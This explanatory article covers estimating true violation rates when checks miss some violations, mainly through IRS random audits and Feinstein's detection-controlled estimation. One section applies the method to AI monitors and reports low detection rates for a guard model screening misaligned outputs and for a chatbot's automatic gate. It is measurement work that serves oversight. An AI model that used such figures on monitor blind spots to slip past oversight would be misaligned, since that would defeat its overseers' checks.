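# Estimating true violation rates when detection is imperfect

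## Why is the number of violations found not the number committed?

Estimating a true violation rate means working out how often people, firms or machines break a rule when the only evidence comes from checks that miss some violations. Tax agencies have worked on this for decades. They examine a sample of returns, total the errors and evasion they find, and try to estimate how much they missed. Companies that build AI systems now face a similar task when they run a model through test tasks, use software to scan the results for misbehavior, and want to know how often the model really misbehaved.

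The goal is to estimate the true violation rate, p, which is the share of cases that contain a violation, whether or not anyone finds it. Epidemiologists call it prevalence. A case can be a tax return, or one conversation between a customer and a chatbot. The observed rate, a, is the share of cases that the check flags. The two rates differ because the check finds only a share of the real violations, called the detection rate, r. In machine learning r is called recall, and in medicine it is called sensitivity.

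### One observed number, two unknowns

Take a check that never flags a clean case. Among N cases, p × N contain a violation, and the check finds a share r of those, so it raises p × r × N flags. Dividing by N gives the observed rate:

a = p × r

Suppose an inspector checks 1,000 cases and flags 60, so a is 6%. The true rate then depends entirely on how accurate the inspector is.

| Detection rate (r) | Violations among the 1,000 cases | True violation rate (p) |
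|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60 | 6% |
| 50% | 120 | 12% |
| 20% | 300 | 30% |
| 6% | 1,000 | 100% |

In all four rows, the inspector flags 60 cases and finds nothing to report in the other 940. Since there are no false alarms, the true rate is at least 6%, but the flags don't limit how much higher it could be. Rearranging the equation gives p = a / r, so the number of violations committed is the number found multiplied by 1/r, which is 2 for an inspector who finds half of them and 5 for one who finds a fifth. This calculation requires knowing r, which can't be determined from the 60 flags.

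Statisticians call this a failure of identification, meaning that the data are consistent with more than one value of the quantity sought. More data of the same kind would not help. With a million cases and 60,000 flags, we would know the flagged rate a very precisely, but the true rate p could still be anywhere between 6% and 100%.

Imperfect detection also distorts comparisons. If the inspector flags 90 cases the next year, violations may have risen by half, or the violation rate p may have stayed at 15% while the detection rate r rose from 40% to 60%. The same problem affects comparisons between groups in the same year. *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection* (Feinstein, 1991) notes that if one group of taxpayers systematically gets the better auditors, that group will look more dishonest than it is. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) similarly cautioned in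 *Distribution of Tax Year 2014-2015 Individual Income Tax and Self-Employment Tax Underreporting* (2024) that the apparently high compliance of high earners might reflect low detection of complicated schemes.

Real checks also flag some clean cases, so the number of flags may exceed the number of violations committed. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of all flags wrong when one item in a thousand breaks the rules.

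### Which cases, and what the check misses

A count of violations can go wrong in two different ways, which people often confuse. Tax enforcement shows the difference well. In an audit, a tax agency official called an examiner checks a return. Some audits consist of letters and phone calls about one or two items, while in others the examiner visits the taxpayer's place of business.

Most audits are operational audits, which means that the agency picked the return because something about it looked suspicious. The IRS has long used a secret formula to score each return for the likelihood of irregularities. Because the formula works, the results of these audits are useless as a measure of the whole population. *Tax Compliance* (Andreoni, Erard and Feinstein, 1998) reports that, around 1990, the average operational audit brought in over $5,500 of additional tax, while the average audit of a randomly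 chosen return brought in $289. Projecting the first figure onto all taxpayers would give an estimate about nineteen times the second. This is selection error, in which the cases examined differ from the cases the investigator wants to know about.

Random selection avoids this bias. The IRS runs a separate program of random audits on a stratified sample. It sorts returns into groups, by income for example, and picks returns at random within each group. Such a sample represents the population of filed returns, apart from chance error. That error can matter when a few very large evaders account for much of the unpaid tax, since a small sample may contain none of them, but it shrinks as the sample grows.

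Random selection doesn't remove detection error, which comes from violations that examiners miss in the returns they examine. *Estimates of the Tax Year 2006 Individual Income Tax Underreporting Gap*, by Bloomquist, Emblom and colleagues, describes an unusually direct measurement of it. In a round of random audits in 1976, examiners worked without third-party information, the reports that employers, banks and others send to the agency about what they have paid a taxpayer. The IRS later compared those reports with the audit findings. For every dollar of unreported income the examiners had found, they had missed another $2.28 that appeared in the reports. So r was about 30%, in a sample with almost no selection error and for income that third parties had already reported.

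Random selection makes *a* a reliable figure for the whole population, but calculating *p* from *a* still requires a value for *r*.

### Counts, amounts and intent

The tax gap is the difference between the tax that people and businesses legally owe and the tax that they pay voluntarily and on time. The IRS (2024) projected it at $696 billion for tax year 2022, roughly 15% of what taxpayers owed. Of this, $539 billion came from underreporting, which means understating tax on a return filed on time, $63 billion from people who did not file on time, and $94 billion from tax that taxpayers reported but did not pay on time. This is still the latest projection, and the IRS lists the update due in the fall of 2025 as delayed (Johnson, *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*).

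A violation rate counts cases, while the tax gap measures dollars. Random audits of sole proprietors (one-owner businesses such as plumbers and gig workers) show how the two can differ. According to GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), a review by the US Congress's audit office, about 65% of them underreported their business income, by an average of about $13,500. About 28% reported it correctly, and the remaining 7.5% overreported it by about $3,500 on average. The official tax gap subtracts such overstatements from the total. All these figures reflect only what examiners found.

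An examiner may find only part of what a taxpayer is hiding. Feinstein observed that missed evasion therefore makes some evaders appear honest and others appear to have evaded less than they did. Earlier models of tax audits had assumed that an examiner finds either all of the evasion on a return or none of it. Feinstein's model allows the examiner to find any fraction.

In a hypothetical set of 100 tax returns, 40 hide $1,000 each. One examiner finds the full amount on 20 of the 40 and nothing on the rest. Another finds $500 on each of the 40. Both find $20,000 of the $40,000, so both have a detection rate of 50% in dollars, and multiplying the dollars found by 2 gives the right total. But the first examiner detects 50% of the cases and the second detects 100%, so doubling the second examiner's case count would give 80 evaders when there are 40.

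Feinstein estimated from audits of 1982 and 1985 tax returns that the average examiner found about 50 cents of every dollar evaded. He advised caution about the absolute level because his model could not always separate how much people evade from how much examiners find. Even if the estimate is accurate, it measures the share of evaded dollars found, not the share of evaders caught.

A violation rate counts honest mistakes as well as deliberate violations. The tax gap includes arithmetic errors and misread rules as well as fraud, and GAO reported that the IRS lacks the data to separate them clearly. Andreoni and colleagues made a rough estimate from random audits of 1988 returns, in which about 40% of households had underpaid, 53% had paid correctly and 7% had overpaid. Hardly anyone overpays on purpose. If honest mistakes are equally likely in either direction, then another 7% of households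 underpaid by mistake, and about two-thirds (53 + 7 + 7) meant to pay what they owed. That assumption is weak, because people probably check a surprisingly high bill more carefully than a surprisingly low one. If so, mistaken underpayments would outnumber mistaken overpayments, and the honest share would be larger.

### Why tax is the best-developed case

Most law enforcement starts with a crime and looks for a suspect. Andreoni and colleagues write that tax agents instead search records for evidence that a violation took place at all. Unlike the police, tax agents have a list of cases they can sample at random, made up of all filed returns, including those that raise no suspicion. People who file no return are missing from the list, so the IRS has to estimate their share separately. The United States began random audits of household returns with tax year 1963 and repeated them about every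 three years until 1988, usually with 45,000 to 55,000 households. In 1998 Andreoni and colleagues knew of no other country that regularly collected data of comparable quality.

Third-party information helps too, because it gives the agency a source on the taxpayer's income that is independent of the taxpayer and the examiner's skill. It also changes behavior, because taxpayers know which payments the agency can see. GAO reports an IRS estimate that people misreport about 1% of income when third parties report most of it, and about 55% when third parties report little or none of it. Misreporting is therefore concentrated where examiners have the least information, so p tends to be high where r is low. A single average multiplier will understate violations in those places and overstate them elsewhere.

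Many examiners each audit many returns, and their results differ. If two examiners receive similar returns and one consistently finds more violations, that is evidence that the other misses some. Detection-controlled estimation (DCE), the statistical model that Feinstein developed and the IRS now uses, relies on these differences. The abstract of *Approaches for Estimating Noncompliance* (1999) lists three general methods for measuring breaches of any law: DCE, intensive data collection on a small part of the population, and comparison of estimates from separate datasets and models. The paper's worked examples all come from US federal taxation.

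### The AI version

In the AI case, an episode is one run of a system on one task or conversation. A monitor reads the episode and decides whether to flag it. It can be a person, a trained classifier or, increasingly, another language model. The terms differ slightly from those in tax research. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for such monitors, uses the miss rate, which is the fraction of bad episodes that the monitor overlooks, or 1 − r.

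An evaluation ends by reporting that the monitor flagged, say, 3 episodes in 10,000, or none. This is the flagged rate, a, but readers are tempted to take it for the true violation rate, p, most of all when it is zero.

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, had the means to check a zero. They studied a chat agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore, with an automatic gate that passes or fails each conversation. In one batch of 100 conversations the gate failed none. Human review of the same transcripts confirmed 23 distinct defects. (Those are defects, and the number of conversations that contained one may be different, so the true rate in that batch was not necessarily 23%.)

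A count of zero is harder to correct than a low count, because multiplying zero by any correction factor still gives zero. The sample size can help limit how high the true rate might be, but only if we also know what share of bad conversations the gate catches. By the standard calculation, zero flags in 100 conversations means, with 95% confidence, that the gate flags fewer than 3.7% of such conversations. If the gate caught a fifth of all bad conversations, the true rate could be as high as 18.5%. If it caught 3.7% of them or fewer, every conversation could be bad.

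This zero arose because the gate failed a conversation only when the agent crashed, gave no reply or tripped a hard-coded test. A language model also graded every conversation, and in a related set of 220 it recorded a suspected bug in 125, but nobody had connected its notes to the gate. The case is therefore weak evidence about how well language models notice problems as monitors. It concerns quality defects in one company's product, and nothing suggests that the agent deliberately misbehaved. The researchers also deliberately over-represented the kinds of scenario that the gate handled worst, which added a selection error to the detection error, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledged.

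Monitors without such a wiring fault can also have low detection rates. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) tested a guard model, which screens another model's outputs. The guard caught on average 34% of misaligned outputs when set to flag 0.5% of clean ones, and 44% when set to flag 2%. The detection rate therefore depended on a threshold that the operator chooses, and the guard missed more than half of misaligned outputs at every setting tested.

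Human reviewers also miss violations, so r is below one for them too. Zhang and colleagues had two annotators independently label the same 80 conversations without seeing the automatic verdicts. One found defects in 15 conversations and the other in 9, with 8 in common. In 7 of the 8 conversations on which they differed, one annotator had missed a real defect.

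## What does a random audit measure, and what does it still miss?

The United States has had two random tax audit programs. The Taxpayer Compliance Measurement Program (TCMP) ended with returns for 1988. The National Research Program (NRP) began with returns for 2001 and still supplies the data for the official estimate of underreported individual income tax. In both programs, the IRS picks returns at random, examiners work out what each taxpayer should have reported, and analysts project the differences onto everyone who filed on time. This estimates *a*, the rate (or dollar amount) of violations that examiners would find if they audited everyone.

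### Drawing and weighting the sample

The IRS stratifies its sample because some of the groups that matter most for tax revenue are small, and a simple random sample of all returns would include too few of their returns. According to GAO, the traditional design groups returns by characteristics such as reported income, self-employment and whether the taxpayer claimed a refundable credit, which the government pays out even when it exceeds the tax due. The IRS can then sample some groups more heavily than others. In the first NRP study, Accounting Today reports, it oversampled high-income returns so that researchers could draw valid conclusions about important subgroups.

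Oversampling distorts the raw totals, and weights undo the distortion. Here is a hypothetical country with a million returns:

| Group | Returns filed | Returns audited | Weight | Violations found | Projected violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary income | 990,000 | 990 | 1,000 | 198 | 198,000 |
| High income | 10,000 | 500 | 20 | 200 | 4,000 |

Of the 1,490 audited returns, 398 (26.7%) had a violation. But each ordinary return in the sample represents 1,000 returns and each high-income return only 20, so the estimate for the country is 202,000 out of 1,000,000, or 20.2%. A simple random sample of the same size would have included about 15 high-income returns, too few to support conclusions about that group.

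In general, the weight of a return is one divided by its chance of selection. The estimated rate is the total weight of the returns with a violation divided by the total weight of all sampled returns. To estimate total dollars, analysts multiply each amount by its return's weight and add up the results. The method works only if every return has some chance of selection and the IRS knows that chance.

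### Why operational audits cannot give a population rate

The IRS selects returns for operational audits because they look suspicious, so an ordinary-looking return may have no chance of selection. Suppose a formula scores returns from 0 to 100 and examiners audit only those above 80. The audits then provide no information about violations in the remaining returns, where they could be rare or merely well hidden. Weighting the audited returns cannot make them represent the others.

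Where the chance of an audit is above zero, it can still vary in ways that nobody intended. A January 2023 study by university researchers and the Treasury Department, reported by Fortune (2024), found that Black taxpayers made 21% of claims for the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a benefit for low- and moderate-income workers, but were the subject of 43% of EITC audits. An estimate for all claimants based on those audits would describe a group with about twice the true share of Black taxpayers. The IRS responded by changing its selection criteria and cutting the number of EITC audits, so the pool of audited claims changed for reasons unrelated to how honestly people claim.

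Operational results also rise and fall with the agency's budget. Holtzblatt (2026), in *The State of Federal Tax Administration in 2026*, told a House subcommittee that the IRS audited 1% of individual returns for 2010 and 0.3% for 2020. Money collected from audits fell from $10 billion to $6.5 billion in fiscal 2025, as enforcement staff left, according to an inspector general's report covered in CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*. Audits can take years, so those that close later may make up some of the drop. Either way, the drop is not evidence that people evaded less.

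An NRP audit and an operational audit of the same return would probably find different amounts. Examiners usually have to check more items in an NRP audit, as Risler, Fieman and colleagues explain in *Estimation of the Underreporting Tax Gap for Tax Years 2014–2016* (2022), the IRS's account of its own methods.

### What happens to a selected return

An examiner does not necessarily check every item on a randomly selected return. In the NRP, IRS staff first classify the return, deciding what kind of audit it needs and which issues the examiner must cover. They compare the return with the third-party documents on file and mark mismatches, as well as items that look large, unusual or questionable. Examiners must always cover certain items, typically those that no document can verify.

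The return then takes one of four routes:

- **No contact.** If the return is simple, matches the documents and seems unlikely to omit anything, the IRS accepts it, and the taxpayer never learns of the selection.
- **Correspondence audit.** An examiner settles a small number of simple issues by phone, fax and mail.
- **Office audit.** A tax compliance officer meets the taxpayer in person.
- **Field audit.** A revenue agent handles the more complicated returns and may visit the taxpayer's place of business.

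Examiners may add issues beyond the mandatory list, and typically do when something they find raises a question. This routing saves effort for the IRS and taxpayers, but it makes the measurement depend on someone's judgment as well as on the random draw. If a person with a simple return also earned cash that no one reported, classification could send the return down the first route, and the sample would record no violation. The risk is presumably small for any one return. The IRS accepts it because a full field audit of every selected taxpayer would be expensive and would intrude on people who mostly have nothing to hide.

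Random audits are slow to produce results. Risler and colleagues say usable data arrive about three years after filing, and the estimate for tax years 2014 to 2016 came out in October 2022.

### Taxpayers who do not respond

Some people the IRS selects never answer the letters or turn up for the interview. The IRS draws the sample at random, but taxpayers decide whether to respond, and those who don't may differ from those who do. Some may know their claim is false, while others may have moved, lost their papers or not understood the letter.

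The IRS publishes two official figures for EITC errors, which differ in how they count taxpayers who do not respond to an audit. The estimate of improper payments, which federal law requires, assumes that these taxpayers are as compliant as similar taxpayers who do respond. The tax gap estimate uses the examiner's decision, which is typically to disallow the whole credit when a taxpayer ignores repeated notices.

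In a made-up example, 800 of 1,000 randomly selected claimants respond, and examiners find errors in 200 of their claims. If the 200 claimants who never reply have the same error rate as those who do, the overall rate is 25%. If every nonrespondent counts as a violation, the rate is 40%, and if all the nonrespondents' claims are valid, it is 20%. The audits alone cannot narrow the range of 20% to 40%, and a larger sample with the same response rate would leave it just as wide.

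In the real data, errors on this credit account for $28 billion of the $278 billion in individual income tax that people underreported each year from 2014 to 2016. Non-response does not explain the whole difference between the two official figures. Risler and colleagues list other causes, including the improper-payment method's assumption that examiners find all the income a claimant misreported.

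A claimant who doesn't respond to an audit loses the credit, whether or not the claim was valid, so non-response can inflate the measured violations on credits. It probably has the opposite effect on unreported income, because the examiner has to prove that the income exists and may find less when the taxpayer hands over no records. Both effects can occur in the same sample.

### Smaller samples and a new way of drawing them

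The first NRP study covered about 45,000 returns for a single year. Starting with tax year 2006, the IRS switched to annual samples of about 14,000, which analysts pool over several years to reach similar reliability. It then cut the program sharply, citing declining resources.

| Tax year | Approximate NRP sample | Design |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 45,000 | Single large study |
| 2006–2015 | 12,500 to 14,200 a year | Annual studies, pooled |
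| 2016 | 3,400 | Only returns with certain tax credits |
| 2017–2018 | 4,000 a year | Updated traditional design |
| 2019 | 8,000 | Half traditional, half chosen with AI models |
| 2020 | 1,500 | AI models only |
| 2021 | 4,000 | AI models only |

The 2016 study was limited to returns involving credits for children, education, low-income work and health insurance premiums, so it contributed only to the figures for certain credits and a few other taxes in the 2014–2016 estimate. The figures for wages, business income and everything else come from 2014 and 2015. Later projections rely on the same evidence. GAO notes that the IRS's figures for 2020 and 2021 generally assume that compliance has not changed since then.

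In the new design, machine-learning models first score every return for its risk of noncompliance and the likely size of any tax change. The IRS then draws two samples. For the first sample of 1,500, it groups returns by how much they might reveal about kinds of noncompliance that are new or that the program has not found recently, and draws at random within each group, so every return has a chance of selection. For the second, it picks 2,500 of the remaining returns that are more likely to produce a large tax change.

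The second sample resembles an operational audit, since the IRS chooses those returns for what it expects to find. Estimates for the whole population must therefore depend heavily on the 1,500. If the violation rate were 40%, a simple random sample of 45,000 returns would estimate it to within about half a percentage point, at 95% confidence. With 1,500 returns, the margin is about 2.5 points. Stratified samples have somewhat different margins. Estimates for small groups lose the most precision. The old samples included more than 2,500 returns with the EITC, and the redesigned ones have included fewer than 500 a year.

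IRS officials told GAO that the smaller samples will make the overall estimate more uncertain, and that they were looking for ways to combine random audits with operational ones. Operational audits are plentiful and might reveal new schemes sooner, but analysts would have to model how each case was chosen, which random selection makes unnecessary.

The IRS dropped the traditional method after tax year 2019, before it had evaluated the replacement. According to GAO's follow-up on its recommendations, by August 2025 the IRS had documented how the models work and written a memo on its annual sampling approach. It had paused work on a process for validating the models in May 2025, citing competing priorities, and its plan for evaluating the new design was still incomplete. It was also working with an outside group on a new way to estimate undetected noncompliance, which it planned to use in a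 tax gap publication due in summer 2026.

The IRS released no tax gap estimate that summer. In *IRS delays release of latest Tax Gap amount*, Bell (2026) relays a New York Times report that the administration had held up the annual figure. The agency's chief executive, Frank Bisignano, reportedly prefers to focus on what he calls the "addressable tax gap". The audit workforce has also shrunk. According to Holtzblatt, one in four revenue agents, who do field audits, left between January and May 2025. By January 2026 the IRS had 17,517 audit and collection staff, almost 10,000 fewer than in fiscal 2024. These figures don't count random-audit examiners separately, but the IRS had already cut its samples when it had more staff, and blamed a lack of resources. Holtzblatt expects Congress to have no reliable data on compliance with the new deductions for tips and overtime before they expire at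 the end of 2028.

### The 1976 document match

A larger sample does not correct for violations that examiners miss. The best direct evidence on how much they miss is still the 1976 comparison of audit findings with third-party documents. It came from a TCMP study, which according to Risler and colleagues was the last in which IRS examiners worked without those documents. Examiners missed $2.28 of unreported income for every $1.00 they found, so the multiplier for estimating the total from the detected amount was 3.28.

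This is direct evidence because the documents came from people who had no part in the audit, and the examiners had not seen them. Comparing the documents with the audit results does not require assuming that some examiners were perfect or modeling how taxpayers decide to cheat. It does depend on the documents being right and on the IRS matching them to the correct taxpayer. If a bank reported a payment twice, for instance, the comparison could have counted nonexistent income as income that an examiner missed.

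For many years, the IRS used the result in its tax gap estimates, multiplying the income that examiners had found without the help of documents, typically by 3.28. If examiners found $1,000 through documents and $500 by other means, the corrected total would be $1,000 + 3.28 × $500 = $2,640.

The multiplier was applied mainly to kinds of income it had not been measured on. The 1976 comparison measured detection only for income that had left a document. Examiners in later studies had those documents, so that income no longer needed such a large correction. Most of the correction went to cash sales, informal work and other income that nobody reports to the IRS.

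Detection there could well be worse, because a shopkeeper who pockets cash may take care to leave no trace, whereas some people who omit bank interest just forgot about it. It could also be better, because an examiner who visits a business can compare its purchases with its reported sales, while a forgotten savings account may leave nothing in the records the taxpayer brings. If examiners find $500 of undocumented income, the total is $1,640 at the 1976 detection rate, $3,333 if they find only 15% of such income, and $833 if they find 60%.

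Feinstein's work gives the old figure some support. When he applied his statistical model to TCMP data, he estimated amounts of undetected income comparable to those the IRS had been assuming. But he worked from differences among examiners, so his estimate could also omit income that all of them miss. Repeating the 1976 study would mean deliberately making audits worse by withholding documents from examiners again, and it would still cover only documented income.

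### Denmark's randomized audits

A later experiment in Denmark shows what random audits find when examiners do have the documents. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, studied a representative, stratified sample of more than 40,000 individual taxpayers. Danish examiners thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the other half. The next year, the tax agency sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people from both halves.

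The Danish audits found evasion of roughly 0.3% of the income that third parties had reported and around 40% of the income that only the taxpayer reported. Most Danish income is in the first category, so the overall evasion rate was modest. American misreporting rates follow a similar pattern, at about 1% and 55%. The 55% and the Danish 40% are not comparable, however, because only the American figure includes an estimate of what examiners missed.

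The Danish examiners probably missed very little evasion on third-party-reported income, since finding it is largely a matter of comparing two records. That category excludes wages that an employer paid in cash and never reported. For self-reported income, the 40% evasion rate is a minimum. The audits provide no record of true income to check the examiners' findings against, so they cannot distinguish a true rate of 45% from one of 70%.

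In the second stage, people who had been audited and people who received a threatening letter declared more self-reported income than the comparison groups did, while their third-party-reported income did not change. A person who declares more after a letter was probably underreporting before, and no examiner had to find the missing income. The extra income still doesn't reveal the detection rate, because some evaders will have ignored the letter and a few nervous taxpayers may have declared more income than they had to.

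IRS officials told GAO that they have trouble validating their estimates through field testing because the agency cannot audit the same taxpayer twice. A second examiner therefore can't re-audit the same returns to find what the first one missed. The IRS does have many random audits by examiners of differing skill, who each worked on different returns.

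## How does detection-controlled estimation work?

Detection-controlled estimation (DCE) uses differences between examiners to estimate how much they miss. Feinstein's 1987 MIT doctoral thesis was titled *Detection controlled estimation*, and he published the method in a journal article of the same name in 1990. He has applied it to tax returns and to safety inspections of US nuclear power plants.

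### Two examiners

Suppose an agency gives 1,000 randomly chosen returns to examiner A and another 1,000 to examiner B. A finds violations on 300 and B on 150, and neither ever flags a clean return. Because the returns were assigned at random, the two groups should have about the same violation rate. The gap is far too large to be chance, so B's detection rate must be about half of A's.

The flags don't reveal how good A is, however, and the answer changes everything else:

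| Share of violations A finds | Share B finds | True violation rate (p) | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 30% | 1.33 |
| 60% | 30% | 50% | 2.22 |
| 30% | 15% | 100% | 4.44 |

In the top row, the two examiners find 75% of violations on average, so the multiplier is 1/0.75, or about 1.33. Multiplying the 450 violations found by it gives 600, or 30% of the 2,000 returns.

The pooled result alone, 450 flags on 2,000 returns, shows that the true rate is at least 22.5%. Knowing that A flagged 30% of a random pile raises that minimum to 30%. It doesn't provide a maximum, because all three rows predict the same flags. The chance that A flags a return is p × r, which is 30% in every row, and for B it is 15%. Auditing more returns would give a more precise ratio between the examiners, but it wouldn't help us choose between the rows. The full model does estimate the true rate, but only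 by making assumptions about the shape of evasion and detection.

### When examiners get different returns

In practice, the IRS sends complicated returns to more specialized staff, so examiners don't audit comparable sets of returns. An examiner who mostly audits business owners will find more violations than an equally skilled colleague who mostly audits wage earners.

Suppose 60% of business returns and 10% of wage returns contain a violation, and examiners C and D both find half of the violations in the returns they audit. C audits 800 business returns and 200 wage returns, and flags 240 + 10 = 250. D audits 200 business returns and 800 wage returns, and flags 60 + 40 = 100. C flags two and a half times as many returns as D because C audits more business returns, even though they are equally good at finding violations. Comparing them within each type of return removes the difference,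 since each flags 30% of business returns and 5% of wage returns.

A small table is enough to make the comparison when there are only two types of return. But Feinstein had data on each filer's income, tax rate, age, marital status, type of business and occupation, and very few returns share the same combination. He therefore used one equation to predict evasion from the filer's characteristics and another to predict detection from the examiner's, and estimated the two together.

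### The all-or-nothing model

In the 1990 version, a filer either evades or doesn't, and an examiner either catches the evasion or misses it. F is the probability that a filer evades, and G is the probability that the examiner catches an evader. F varies by filer and G by examiner. The likelihood of a return is the probability, under the model, of what the examiner reported about it.

For a return with a detected violation, the filer must have evaded and the examiner must have caught it:

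likelihood = F × G

A return on which the examiner found nothing could have come about in two ways. Either the filer was honest, or the filer evaded and the examiner missed it:

likelihood = (1 − F) + F × (1 − G) = 1 − F × G

An ordinary analysis of audit results treats all of these returns as honest. DCE gives each of them some probability of hidden evasion, which is higher when the filer resembles known evaders and the examiner has a poor record of detecting evasion.

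The all-or-nothing assumption is a problem when examiners find something on most returns. In the 1982 data that Feinstein used, examiners found understated income on 66% of returns, after weighting. If an examiner always finds everything or nothing, all the evasion examiners missed must be on the other 34%. The model can't represent an examiner who finds half of the evasion on every return. The average detection rate for evaders also couldn't be 50%, since that would mean 132% of filers evaded.

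### Finding part of the evasion

Feinstein's 1991 model replaces both yes-or-no outcomes with quantities. The evasion equation predicts how much income a filer hides:

hidden amount = X₁β₁ + ε₁, or zero if that sum is negative

X₁ stands for the filer's characteristics and β₁ for the weight on each one. The last term, ε₁, covers everything about the filer that isn't in the data. Feinstein assumed that it follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with an average of zero and a spread of σ₁. Economists call an equation like this, which sets negative values to zero, a tobit model.

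Suppose a certain kind of filer's characteristics add up to −$1,000 and σ₁ is $2,000. About 31% of these filers have an ε₁ large enough to bring the sum above zero, and the rest hide nothing. About 2% hide more than $3,000. The equation therefore uses the same numbers to predict how many people evade and how much they hide.

The detection equation has the same form, but it predicts the share of the hidden amount that the examiner finds:

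share found = X₂β₂ + ε₂, set to zero if negative and to one if above one

X₂ includes the examiner's pay grade, the number of extra forms attached to the return and, for examiners with enough cases, an individual effect that raises or lowers the share of evasion that examiner usually finds. The random term ε₂ allows for an examiner having a good or bad day. If the sum is 0.3, the examiner finds 30% of the evasion, and if it is 1.5, the examiner finds all of it.

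The spread of ε₂ determines both how often examiners find everything and how often they find nothing. Feinstein recognized this as a severe restriction and suggested that later work give the two outcomes separate parameters.

The likelihood of a return with no finding still comes from adding up two possibilities, an honest filer and a complete miss. A return with a finding is now harder, because $1,000 of detected income could be all that the filer hid or a small part of it. If an examiner finds an amount y, the likelihood is

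g(y) × C + ∫ g(h) × k(y | h) dh, over all amounts h larger than y

Here g(h) is the likelihood that a filer with these characteristics hides the amount h, C is the chance that the examiner finds everything, and k(y | h) is the likelihood that the examiner finds y when the filer hid h. The integral adds up all the ways the examiner could have found only part of the evasion.

A simplified example replaces the integral with a short list. Suppose 82% of a certain kind of filer hide nothing, and the rest hide one of three amounts. The examiner finds everything 20% of the time, half of it 40% of the time, a fifth of it 25% of the time, and nothing the remaining 15%. The examiner reports $1,000 on a return. There are three explanations:

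| Amount hidden | Filers who hide it | Share the examiner found | Chance of finding that share | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 10% | All | 20% | 2.0% |
| $2,000 | 6% | Half | 40% | 2.4% |
| $5,000 | 2% | A fifth | 25% | 0.5% |

The total, 4.9%, is the likelihood of the $1,000 finding. The most likely explanation is that the filer hid $2,000 and the examiner found half. Averaged over the three explanations, the hidden income is about $1,900. The likelihood that the examiner reports nothing is 82% + 18% × 15% = 84.7%, and about one in 31 of the returns with no finding belongs to an evader.

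In practice, nobody knows these percentages in advance. A computer tries values for the weights and spreads, calculates the likelihood of every return, and multiplies the likelihoods together. It keeps adjusting the values until it finds the set that makes the actual audit results most probable. This standard statistical procedure is called maximum likelihood.

*Statistical Analysis of Compliance Using the NRP Data* (Feinstein, 2004), presented at an IRS research conference, outlines a later version that also models the classification step before a random audit.

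### The 1991 study

In a study funded by the IRS, Feinstein estimated the model on random audits from the Taxpayer Compliance Measurement Program. He used 2,267 returns for 1982 and 3,050 for 1985, all from four IRS districts chosen to resemble the country as a whole. For 1985 he dropped 100 returns at random because the full set would not fit in the computer's memory. The IRS database did not include examiners' names, so they had to be copied by hand from the original audit checksheets.

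Weighting matters in this sample. Business owners filed 32% of the sampled 1982 returns before weighting but only 11% after, and farmers filed 25% before and 3.2% after.

The model includes an individual effect only for examiners with 15 or more cases, because a handful of audits is weak evidence of an examiner's skill. There were 43 such examiners in each year, though not the same 43, and they handled 44% of the weighted cases in 1982 and 40% in 1985. The model bases the other examiners' detection rates only on their pay grade and the complexity of the return.

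Before fitting the model, Feinstein calculated the share of cases in which each of the 43 examiners found any evasion. These raw rates ranged from 25% to above 90%, with about half of the examiners above 60%. The rates are poor measures of skill. An honest return lowers an examiner's rate even though there was nothing to find, and a return counts as a complete success even when the examiner found only a little of the evasion. The rates also aren't adjusted for how difficult each examiner's returns were.

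The fitted model showed large differences between examiners after controlling for the filers they had. The individual examiner effects were highly significant as a group, and Feinstein concluded that differences in detection explain at least as much of the variation in detected evasion as differences between filers do. He also tested and strongly rejected an ordinary tobit model, which assumes that examiners find everything. These results don't depend on knowing the absolute level of detection, so they are among the more reliable in the study. They suggest that better training or hiring of examiners could bring in substantially more revenue.

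The estimated spread in the share found was 0.24 in both years. For an examiner who finds 50% on average, as the typical one did, this implies about a 2% chance of finding everything and the same chance of finding nothing. Most of the income such an examiner misses is therefore on returns the examiner has flagged.

Some estimates for particular groups changed sharply between years. In 1982, the estimated detection rate was 50% for junior examiners and 37% for senior ones. In 1985, it was 34% for junior examiners and 52% for senior ones. Feinstein suggested that senior examiners had improved relative to their colleagues. That is a very large change for three years, and the IRS may instead have assigned cases differently in ways the equations didn't capture.

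The estimated effect of tax rates also depended on whether Feinstein pooled the data across years. When he analyzed each year separately, filers who faced a higher marginal tax rate (the tax on an extra dollar of income) evaded more. But within one year the tax rate rises with income, so the two effects are hard to separate. Tax rates changed between 1982 and 1985, so pooling the years allowed him to compare people with the same income who faced different rates. In the pooled model, higher tax rates were associated with less evasion, and income made almost no difference. Feinstein found that result more intuitive, although the pooled model fitted the data significantly worse than the separate ones.

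The basic model assumes that the random terms in the two equations are independent, so an examiner is no more likely to find income hidden by an unusually determined evader than by anyone else with the same characteristics. Feinstein dropped this assumption in one version for 1982 and estimated a correlation of 0.8. Where people hid more than their characteristics would predict, examiners also found a larger share. This makes sense if examiners look harder when they notice warning signs that aren't in the data. In this version, examiners' detection rates ranged from 40% to 70%, a narrower spread than in the basic model.

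### From detection rates to a tax gap

To calculate the multiplier, Feinstein averaged the detection rates of the 43 examiners, weighted by their caseloads, and divided one by the result. He got 1.94 for 1982 and 1.96 for 1985.

An average detection rate weighted by caseload can give the wrong total if some examiners handle returns with much more hidden income than others do. Suppose two examiners have 100 returns each. One finds 80% of $100,000, and the other finds 20% of $300,000. Their average detection rate is 50%, but together they found $140,000 of $400,000, or 35%. Dividing what they found by 50% gives $280,000, well short of the true total. Feinstein described a way to also weight the average by the expected amount of evasion on each return, but did not use it.

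The margins of error for the multipliers are unclear. He gives ±0.42 for 1982 and ±0.49 for 1985, and his text describes these as 90% confidence intervals. His table of multipliers labels the same numbers as standard errors. If they are standard errors, the 90% intervals are about 1.6 times as wide:

| | Multiplier | If ±0.42 and ±0.49 are 90% intervals | If they are standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
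| 1982 | 1.94 | 1.52 to 2.36 | 1.25 to 2.63 |
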